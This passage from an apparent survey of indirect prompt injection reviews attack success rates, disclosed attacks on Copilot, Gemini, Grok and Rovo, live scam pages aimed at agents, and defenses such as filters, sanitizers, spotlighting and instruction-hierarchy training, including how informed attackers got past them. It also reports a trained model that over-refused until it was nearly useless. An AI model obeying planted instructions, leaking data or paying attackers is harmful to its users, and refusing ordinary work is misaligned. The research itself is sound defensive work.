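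Security vendors publish rankings that include newer models, but the vendors choose the attacks and often sell protection against them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* lists attack success rates of 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, with margins of error of 2 to 4 points. PromptArmor labels these rates "k=5". If that means at least one success in five tries, the rates would be higher than single-attempt rates for the same attacks. The ranking justifies testing these models further, but it is not strong evidence that one is safer than another.

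The results for GPT-5.6 show how much a rate depends on the test:

| Source | Test | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One fixed wording, agents with tools | 0–0.6% |
| OpenAI, as reported by TechRepublic | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| PromptArmor | Long office tasks, attacks based on real cases | 33.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claimed authority, long documents without tools | 61% |

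The 3.77% and 33.3% figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other two rows may describe a different version. The gap from nearly zero to 61% is too large for a version difference alone to explain. Liu and colleagues' attacker mostly wanted a verdict or summary that the model had to produce anyway, whereas Guo and colleagues' attacker wanted an agent to take an extra action.

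## What attackers have needed against deployed products

Success rates in tests depend heavily on the attacker's goal and the test's assumptions. Attacks on deployed products show what attackers have needed outside tests. In the cases below, from 2025 and 2026, the attacker needed to plant text in only a single email, one or two calendar invitations, or one web page or site.

Most of these cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attacked a product to show that it was vulnerable. Researchers have also found injections that strangers planted on live websites. This shows that people are attempting these attacks, but not that any agent has followed the injected instructions. None of these cases documents a confirmed loss, meaning a real victim whose agent took the attacker's action.

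### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The firm's write-up, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), explains that the attacker only had to send the employee one email, from any address. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer.

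Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including earlier messages and retrieved documents, so the data the attacker got depended partly on what the employee had asked.

The email was very long because the sender couldn't know what the employee would ask, and covering many subjects made Copilot more likely to read it when answering a question. The length wasn't needed to make Copilot follow the email's instructions. Ravia notes that several separate emails could be used instead of one long one.

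The attack also had to get past several protections. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) list a classifier that screens text for injections, a filter that removes outside links from answers, and browser rules on which sites the chat window may contact. If the browser rules had held, the employee would have had to click a link. Reddy and Gujral worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack.

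Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to limit its use of outside messages. The finders' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have helped, while Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a summary page from the same team, says organizations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. Microsoft may have added that option with the fix.

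Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. A June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, though neither score measures how often the attack would work. Microsoft rated it higher because it assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data.

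### Calendar invitations to Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, mainly through the titles of calendar invitations. The attacker needed only the target's email address. Most of the attacks took one invitation, but leaking the titles of the user's other meetings took two. The published invitation titles are roughly 35 to 100 words long, so these attacks needed far less text than EchoLeak.

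The user had to ask Gemini about upcoming events, as many people routinely do. In most of the demonstrations, Gemini acted when the user then sent another ordinary message, such as a thank-you. Depending on the invitation, it deleted a calendar event, opened the windows of an apartment, switched on a boiler or started a Zoom video call. The researchers used only their own accounts, so no outsider was harmed.

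Users' exposure depended on whether they had set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or, most strictly, only after they responded to the invitation by email.

Nassi and colleagues rate most of their attacks "very likely", but this is not a measured success rate. They average six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. A typical attack gets

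(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 up counts as very likely. The scores describe how easy an attack is to attempt. An attack that failed nine times out of ten could get the same rating.

The researchers told Google in February 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but listed changes: more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injections. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection requires ongoing work rather than a single fix.

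### Grok and Rovo

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a demonstration against Grok by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. The attacker needed control of one web page and a user who asked Grok to summarize it. The page contained instructions disguised in a form that input filters don't recognize. Grok then sent the user's chats and other personal information to the attacker.

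Grok's maker had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared in August. Unlike the EchoLeak email, the page could affect only users who asked about it, so an attacker would also have to draw people to it.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, researchers made Rovo, Atlassian's workplace agent, send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The attack bypassed the organization's controls on web search.

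### Two campaigns on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns that attackers were already running. One used a website that posed as documentation for a programming library and demanded about $3 for a license key. The attacker wrote the whole site and filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly. The demand appeared both in hidden text addressed to AI agents and on the visible page for human developers. A user would only have to give an agent a coding task that led it to the site, but the agent would need a way to pay.

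Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox with no real money, and four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of models, not of attempts, so it can't be compared with the attack success rates in earlier sections. The test agent had no spending limit, but a limit might not have stopped such a small payment. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media he suspected the attackers had kept the price low to stay within typical limits.

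The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may come from earlier attacks. The site also took card payments, which wouldn't appear in the wallet, so the wallet's records can't show whether any agent paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". Zscaler's report shows attempts by real attackers and payments in its own sandbox, but it doesn't show that any user lost money.

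The other campaign used a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers used hidden text to ask AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources. This fits the earlier point that honest sources help a model reject a false claim. Neither campaign relied on a flaw in one product, and the only change Zscaler reports is that its security software now detects the sites.

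### How common injections are on the web

For a survey of the public web published in April 2026, Google researchers searched for typical injection phrases in an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were simple and often looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying counts, so the absolute increase is unknown.

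For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.2 billion pages from the same archive, dated October 2025, and confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, or about eight per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, which the table groups by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because an injection can have more than one purpose.

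| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine asked only for the system prompt. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the archive. People who post their own material on a platform, such as job advertisements, wrote another 18%, and 2% came from comments and similar contributions. These percentages count injections rather than people, and one operator can put the same text on many pages. The operators' 9,731 injections came from only 179 hosts, whereas injections in material posted on platforms often come from many separate contributors.

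Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of these injections on 13 models, using four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when they received the page as plain text and 0.2% when they received the server's full response, but the full response was often too long and caused errors in 26% of runs. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%. The models only had to summarize a page, without tools, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would pay a stranger or leak a file.

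Both surveys' counts are probably too low, because a search for known phrases would miss disguised text like that on the Grok page. The surveys also left out most social media and could not include private mailboxes or calendars, which were the routes into Copilot and Gemini. A low count on public web pages is therefore weak evidence about the risk from email.

### What disclosed cases can show

Researchers publish the attacks that work. Someone who sent 300 test emails before one succeeded could write almost the same report as someone who succeeded on the first try, and Ravia gives no count of failed attempts. EchoLeak proves that one email could be enough against Copilot in early 2025, but it doesn't show how often such an email would have worked. The number of disclosures doesn't measure the success rate either, because it also depends on how many researchers are looking and which products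 they choose.

Successful attacks can also go unreported, because criminals have little reason to publish their methods and victims may not notice anything wrong. According to Reddy and Gujral, an EchoLeak victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. Some victims may therefore have suffered losses in these cases, even though none has been confirmed.

Attackers in these cases controlled about as little text as those in laboratory tests, who usually control one source. An email sender controls the whole message but knows much less than the entrants in the public competition, who saw the whole conversation. The owner of a malicious website may not even know which assistant will visit.

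Attackers can make up for some of this by testing many versions on their own accounts and sending the victim only the one that worked. Nassi and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own accounts.

Attackers also have to get their text read, which AgentDojo and similar tests largely take for granted. The EchoLeak finders used a long email for this, the payment scammers used search rankings, and Nassi and colleagues relied on a question that people ask often. Even after the model obeys, the product may still block the result, for example by removing a link or asking the user to confirm. For a deployed product, the earlier equation therefore needs a third factor:

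P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(model obeys | exposure) × P(product lets the action through | model obeys).

Suppose the agent reads the attacker's text 20% of the time, obeys it in 50% of those cases, and gets the resulting action past the product's controls in 10% of the cases where it obeys. The attack then causes harm 1% of the time, although a laboratory test of obedience alone would measure a 50% success rate. Several of Microsoft's and Google's changes, such as link filters and confirmation requests, mainly lower the last of these three rates, so they can make a product safer even if the model is just as likely to obey the text.

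## Token budgets as a defense

Link filters and confirmation requests act after a model has obeyed an attacker. Developers can also step in earlier by limiting the tokens or steps an agent uses on a task. Such a limit can apply to three different things:

- A reading budget caps how much untrusted text enters the context. It can lower the chance that the agent reads the attacker's text at all.
- A step budget caps how many tool calls the agent makes. It can end the task before the agent reaches the attacker's text or finishes what the attacker asked for.
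- A reasoning budget sets how many tokens the model writes to itself before it acts. Here a larger budget might be safer, because the model has more room to notice that an instruction didn't come from the user.

### Cutting text short

The simplest reading budget is truncation, in which the software keeps the first part of a tool's output and drops the rest. This removes planted instructions only if they come after the cut, and an attacker who writes the whole source can put them at the front. In the earlier tests on long documents, instructions at the front still succeeded 53% to 100% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the task.

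The effect also depends on how the developer divides the budget. Suppose an inbox holds 12 unread emails of 300 tokens each, one of them hostile, and the developer allows 1,200 tokens of email. If the software loads four whole emails at random, the agent reads the hostile one a third of the time. If it loads the first 100 tokens of all 12, the agent always reads the first 100 tokens of the hostile one. Only the first method lowers the chance that the agent reads any of the hostile email, and it does so by leaving out two thirds of the user's mail. If the software loaded the four newest emails instead, an attacker could improve the odds by sending another email.

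### Choosing relevant passages

Software can also keep the passages that best match the user's request, wherever they appear. Phan and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called MINE, for text that a search program has retrieved. MINE doesn't look for signs of an attack. It works in four steps:

1. Split: the filter divides the text at sentence boundaries and joins neighboring sentences until each passage has at least 50 characters.
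2. Score: an embedding model turns the user's question and each passage into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The filter then looks for a set of passages that is close to the question and whose members are close to one another.
3. Select: it keeps the five best passages from a short context or the 40 best from a long one.
4. Order: it puts the best passage first, because models often overlook material in the middle of a long input, and tells the model to answer only from the passages it kept.

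The score for a set of passages is

−½ log(1 − s²) − αV.

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the passages, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. V is the average squared distance of the passages from their own average, and α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, controls how heavily the score penalizes scattered passages. The first term is 0.51 when s = 0.8 and 0.05 when s = 0.3. An instruction to write an advertisement, planted in an article about a palace, lowers the score by reducing s, because it has little to do with the question, and by increasing V, because it has little to do with the other passages.

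A text with n passages has 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to check one by one. The filter instead starts with equal weights for all passages, adjusts them in 20 small steps that raise the score, and keeps the passages with the largest weights.

The five fixed attacks described earlier had an average ASR of 0.4% to 1.6% with the filter, depending on the model and the context length, compared with 70% to 87% without a defense. The filter also barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Llama-3.1-70B answered 92.2% of the short-context questions correctly with it and 92.5% without it.

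The size of the reading budget explains only part of these results. Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler method that ranks passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the top five. With this method, the ASR was 7.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.6% for Qwen3-30B, compared with about 0.5% for both models with the full filter. Both methods kept five passages, so the difference came from which passages they chose.

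### An attacker who knows the filter

Phan and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how the filter worked and all its settings. This attacker planted two passages in each document, both matched to the document's subject. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B with the filter on.

| | Short contexts | Long contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of five fixed attacks | 0.55% | 0.43% |
| ASR, informed attacker | 4.76% | 23.20% |
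| Correct answers, fixed attacks | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| Correct answers, informed attacker | 85.5% | 65.1% |

Fixed attacks succeeded about as often in long contexts as in short ones, but the informed attacker succeeded about five times as often in long contexts. This may be because the filter kept 40 passages from a long context instead of five, so a planted passage didn't have to rank as high. Phan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also tried only one attack design, and another might succeed more often.

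The filter still did much better than no defense, since the same attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on the undefended model. A competing detector, trained on labeled attacks, reduced this attack's success rate to 0%. However, it removed so much of the surrounding text that the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly in short contexts and 23% in long ones, which shows that a defense can reach a low ASR by deleting most of what the model needs.

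The filter also did well on 510 InjecAgent cases, which involve tool calls. It cut the share of valid runs in which the model chose the attacker's tool to 0.1% for Qwen3-30B and 2.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. But this version barely limited how much the model read, because it could keep up to 80% of the passages. Tool outputs in InjecAgent are short records with named fields, and a planted instruction stands out among them. Phan and colleagues also had to change the splitting step, because such records lack the sentence breaks it relies on. They did not test an informed attacker here. With the filter, Llama-3.1-70B produced a valid tool call in only 90% of runs, compared with 99% without it.

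Filtering text by relevance works less well when the attacker's goal resembles the user's task. In the online store tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks worked best when they promoted a product from the category the user was shopping for. A review that does this is relevant to the request, so a filter would probably keep it. Broad requests pose a similar problem because every email is relevant when a user asks an assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

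### Rewriting tool outputs

Filters that keep or drop whole passages can't remove just part of one, but other defenses can by editing the text itself. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes the goal for long contexts as removing the injected tokens before the main model reads them, without slowing the system much or interfering with the user's task.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple version in which a second language model does the editing. Their sanitizer receives the user's request and each tool's output, rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection, and passes only the new version to the agent. They also built a minimizer that, before each tool call, removes any data from the call that the user's task doesn't require, such as a home address in a web search.

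The next table shows their results for GPT-4o on a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The minimizer mainly stopped attacks that tried to steal data, because it limits what the agent sends out but not what it reads. It also removed details that some tasks needed. The sanitizer stopped every attack and raised utility under attack by 19 percentage points, but lowered utility by 9 points when there was no attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the sanitizer. They found that the sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed in two of them, and attributed the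 other seven to the agent's own mistakes.

The sanitizer roughly halved input tokens but multiplied output tokens by 2.7, as expected when a model has to rewrite each tool result. Rewriting can therefore shorten what the agent reads and still cost more, because developers usually pay more per output token than per input token.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the common test suites are too easy and partly broken, so they don't treat the 0% as proof that the problem is solved. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails whether or not it obeys the attacker. In others, a correct result counts as a failure because the agent also sent an extra message. After the researchers fixed such cases, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72% with no defense.

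The problem was worse in Agent Security Bench, another test suite, which adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR without a defense fell from 74% to 9%, lower than the 16% they had measured with the sanitizer on the original version. The 16% also contradicts their abstract, which claims perfect security on all four suites they used. They attribute the 16% to the way the suite scores harmless tool calls.

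They then wrote stronger attacks and tried them in stages on AgentDojo's Slack suite, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. The sanitizer blocked all the standard attacks. Seven new templates, which disguise the planted text as harmless background data, raised the ASR to 12.5%. In the last stage, a language model that knew about the defense revised each attack for up to ten rounds, which raised the total ASR to 30%.

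The 30% figure counts a case as broken if any of these attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. But an attacker who can buy or copy the same product can also make many attempts. The sanitizer is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text to mislead it, just as they can with the agent. Unless the sanitizer lets through only fixed types of data, such as dates or prices, the attacker still has some influence over what the agent reads.

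### Scanning documents in segments

Software can also run a detector on a document and block anything suspicious, instead of editing the document. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on their long documents, using the claimed-authority attack. Two flagged every clean document, and two others missed every attack. PIShield, one of the better detectors, raised no false alarms but missed 13% of the attacks in code review and 85% in email.

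A short planted passage might be easier to find in a short piece of text. Liu and colleagues therefore split each document into segments, ran each detector on every segment, and flagged the document if any segment looked suspicious. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance for any detector.

The formula for repeated attempts explains much of the increase in false alarms, because every segment is another chance for an error. A detector that seems accurate on single paragraphs can therefore be useless on long documents. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments and its errors are independent, a clean 10,000-token paper sets off at least one false alarm 18% of the time when split into 20 segments of 500 tokens, and 63% of the time when split into 100 segments of 100 tokens.

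Shorter documents did help one defense, PromptLocate, which tries to find the planted passage in a suspicious document and delete it. In the paper review task, the attack got past PromptLocate 13% of the time when the model read only an abstract, 19% with two more sections, and 45% with the full paper. (The main results give 56% for full papers, which would make the rise steeper.) With no defense, the attack succeeded 92% of the time even on the abstract, so reading less did not protect the model by itself. It also has the drawback that the model must judge a paper from its abstract.

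### Fewer steps

A limit on tool calls is easy to set, and agent software often includes one to stop an agent from running forever. Rashidi tested limits of three, five and seven turns on the GPT-4o-mini agent described earlier, with the planted text in the result of the first, second or third tool call. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in the 20 scenarios for each combination of limit and placement.

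| Turn limit | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 65% | 20% | 10% |

The limit made no measurable difference. The 65% is only one more success than the 60%. Rashidi's abstract accordingly calls the success rate stable.

However, a diagram of the study's design in the same paper lists rates of 10%, 65% and 65% for the three limits at the first tool call, along with a claim that a limit of three blocks the attack. This appears to be an error. The detailed counts show 12 hijacks in 20 runs (60%) with a limit of three, and the 10% matches the rate for the third tool call. The diagram makes a strict turn limit look like a strong defense, but the results show no benefit.

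The limit had little effect because both the user's task and the attack were short. In one typical run, the agent read an email thread with planted text and then sent a message to the attacker. A hijack like this needs one tool call to read the text and one to act on it. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop the agent from acting on any email it read, which would rule out most of the work people want from agents.

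The study covers only a narrow range of conditions. Every task could be solved with three tools, and the agent often needed fewer. For example, when the limit was three and the planted text was in the third result, the agent finished before making a third call in 13 of 20 runs, so a higher limit would not have changed those runs. Rashidi set the limits through the software's count of internal steps (11 for a limit of three), which may have allowed more than three tool calls. Twenty runs per cell are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. A turn limit might matter more against an attacker whose goal takes many steps, such as copying a large set of files and then deleting the originals, but Rashidi didn't test such goals.

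### More reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they answer or call a tool. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more of this text makes attacks fail. Using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, they measured the attack success rate (ASR) at different combinations of requested reasoning and attacker effort.

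In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore everything inside a marked block. The attacker wrote the text in the block, trying to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could write more text or make more tries. But at any given text length or number of tries, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer.

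One exception was that a little more reasoning at the low end raised the attack's success rate when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted.

Their test closest to an agent's work gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. The attacker planted instructions in the page telling the model to output a single word instead. Planting more of them made the attack more likely to succeed, but when the model reasoned for long enough, the success rate fell to zero in most settings. The model had no tools, though, and the attacker's request was so unlike a normal answer that careful reading was enough to expose it.

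Zaremba and colleagues stress that reasoning helps only when it is clear what the model should do. It didn't reliably help against requests for harmful information, where a rephrased question could fall in a gray area. An agent might face the same problem if a user asks it to pay an invoice that gives a new bank account, because more thinking won't reveal whether the change is genuine.

They also found two ways reasoning can fail. Some attack texts led the model to reason less, which made it easier to fool, and o1-mini was more vulnerable to this than o1-preview. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in a typical run, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Requesting more reasoning lowers the average risk, but an unusually long chain of reasoning doesn't mean a run is safe.

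### The results on open models

In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software prompted a model to continue if it stopped early, and when it reached its budget, ended the reasoning and prompted it for an answer.

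Each injection test contained a main instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction inside it. Robustness was the share of cases in which the model ignored the unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B's robustness rose from about 35% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 75% with 16,000, so the attack still worked about a quarter of the time at the larger budget.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the model more chances to recall and apply this rule. A developer who raises the reasoning budget without stating such a rule may gain less.

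Wu and colleagues' main reservation is that some models now call tools while they are still reasoning, so an attacker can succeed even if the model's final answer is harmless. They simulated this by telling open models that they could make tool calls while reasoning. For a reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4, robustness fell from 100% with 100 reasoning tokens to about 87% with 8,000. They argue that each additional token is another opportunity for an unsafe call. The models had no real tools, so the test is only preliminary evidence about working agents.

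Wu and colleagues also counted how often the model followed the planted instruction in its reasoning, regardless of its final answer. By this measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. They consider this less worrying for prompt injection than for protecting secrets such as passwords, because an attacker who wants the model to take an action gains nothing if it follows the instruction only in its reasoning.

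*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives one reason why reasoning can change whether an agent obeys an injection. It measures how much of the variation in obedience is already settled when the agent reads the injection. For the small open model Qwen3-8B in banking tasks, the share was about 0.9 without reasoning, and switching reasoning on lowered it by 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.46). Reasoning therefore left more of the decision open, though it could still go either way. Noticing the injection did not ensure that the agent rejected it, since the agent had discussed it early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted.

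A larger budget also does nothing if the model doesn't use it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), which did not involve attacks, Claude Opus 5 used a median of 420 tokens per turn when allowed up to 32,000 reasoning tokens per request, and 387 when allowed up to 4,000. The gains that Wu and colleagues measured came from making models reason for longer, which raising the limit alone might not do.

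Extra computation doesn't always prevent injections, even in a defense designed to use it. SecInfer, which uses extra computation at answer time, kept the attack success rate to at most 1% on three earlier test suites with short inputs, but the rate averaged 91% on the long documents that Liu and colleagues tested. Length can't fully explain this, because the attack also succeeded 92% of the time when the model read only a paper's abstract.

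### Long attacks and short ones

Some attacks depend on length, and a reading budget could weaken or exclude them. In one attack that Zaremba and colleagues tested, the attacker fills the context with examples of the behavior they want the model to copy. The success rate rose with the number of tokens the attacker supplied, so a cap on untrusted text would make this attack much weaker. In their browsing test, repeating an instruction on a web page helped the attacker, and a cap would also limit the number of repetitions. The EchoLeak email covered many subjects so that Copilot would retrieve it. It would have matched fewer questions if Copilot had indexed only the opening lines of outside emails.

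Other attacks are too short for a token budget to help. The 11-word request in the paper review task succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4.1. It takes about 15 tokens, so a 1,000-token budget has room for more than 60 copies. A 200-token budget would still have room for 13 copies but would be too small for a 300-token email.

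## Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

If a limit on how much text an agent reads is large enough for an ordinary email, it also leaves room for a short attack. Developers can instead give the model the whole text and help it recognize that the text came from outside. Some add labels or warnings to the prompt, while others train the model to give text from tools less authority than the user's request. Many of these defenses work well against the fixed attacks in common test suites, but much worse in long documents or against attackers who keep revising their text.

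### Labels, reminders and spotlighting

The simplest defenses add a few words or symbols around the untrusted text:

- Delimiters mark where the text begins and ends, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them.
- A reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the data.
- Repeating the request, also called sandwiching, puts the user's request after the untrusted text as well as before it.

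Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) went further in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* by changing the untrusted text itself, so that every part of it shows where it came from. In datamarking, the software replaces each space with an unusual character. In encoding, it converts the whole text to a format such as base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decodes the text as it works. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

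The test used 1,000 documents with planted text that asked the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without a defense, the attack succeeded 50–60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt barely changed the success rate, and delimiters roughly halved it. Datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%.

Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four language benchmarks, but encoding caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to make many more mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the benchmarks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiters because more effective methods are also easy to set up, and they warn that an attacker who learns the system prompt could imitate the delimiters.

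Spotlighting may also work for a reason its designers didn't intend. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. This version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text, which made the model less likely to act on it. If that is the main effect, the defense depends partly on making instructions hard to read, and a model that is better at reading damaged text might be less protected.

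Labeling untrusted text protected agents with tools less. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five fixed attacks on AgentDojo tasks with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time on average with no defense, 29% with spotlighting and 17% with the request repeated. In the tool-call test by Phan and colleagues, the attack success rate stayed at 93–98% with a reminder and 71–96% with delimiters. Repeating the request lowered it to 12–34%, but the agent then produced a valid tool call in only about 78% of runs, versus about 99% without a defense.

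### Training a model to rank instructions

A label is only text in the context, and a model may not have learned to give it much weight. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second and text from tools last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, it should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it can't continue without following it.

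The training examples cover both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In the web browsing examples, another language model planted instructions in search results, and the correct output was the answer given before they were added.

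Training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. It worked far better than a system prompt that described the same ranking. The trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

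For browsing and tool use, they treated every instruction in the returned text as a conflict. But some tasks require the agent to act on that text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The agent can use a ranking to determine that the notice can't set a new goal, but not whether the new amount is genuine.

### Learning from pairs of answers

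*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, built on this method to protect agents. Each training example has three parts:

- x is an input with an instruction planted in its data. For example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish and an unrelated question about yoga.
- y₊ is the preferred answer, which gives the recipe and ignores the question.
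- y₋ is the rejected answer, which responds to the question about yoga.

Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)]),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. No one has to write the answers by hand. The original model produces the preferred one from the clean input and the rejected one from the planted instruction alone.

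In training, SecAlign always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's request. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

| | No defense | Trained with text at the end | Trained with text at either end |
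|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent ASR | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

The agent in the middle column has the lowest attack success rates but is nearly useless. In one case, it responded to the user's request with an empty message.

### The same defenses in long documents

Liu and colleagues tested the smaller version of this model, Meta SecAlign 8B, on their four long-document tasks. On three earlier benchmarks with short inputs, its ASR was 0–1%. The next table compares its long-document results under the claimed-authority attack with those of Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was trained from.

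| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign 8B |
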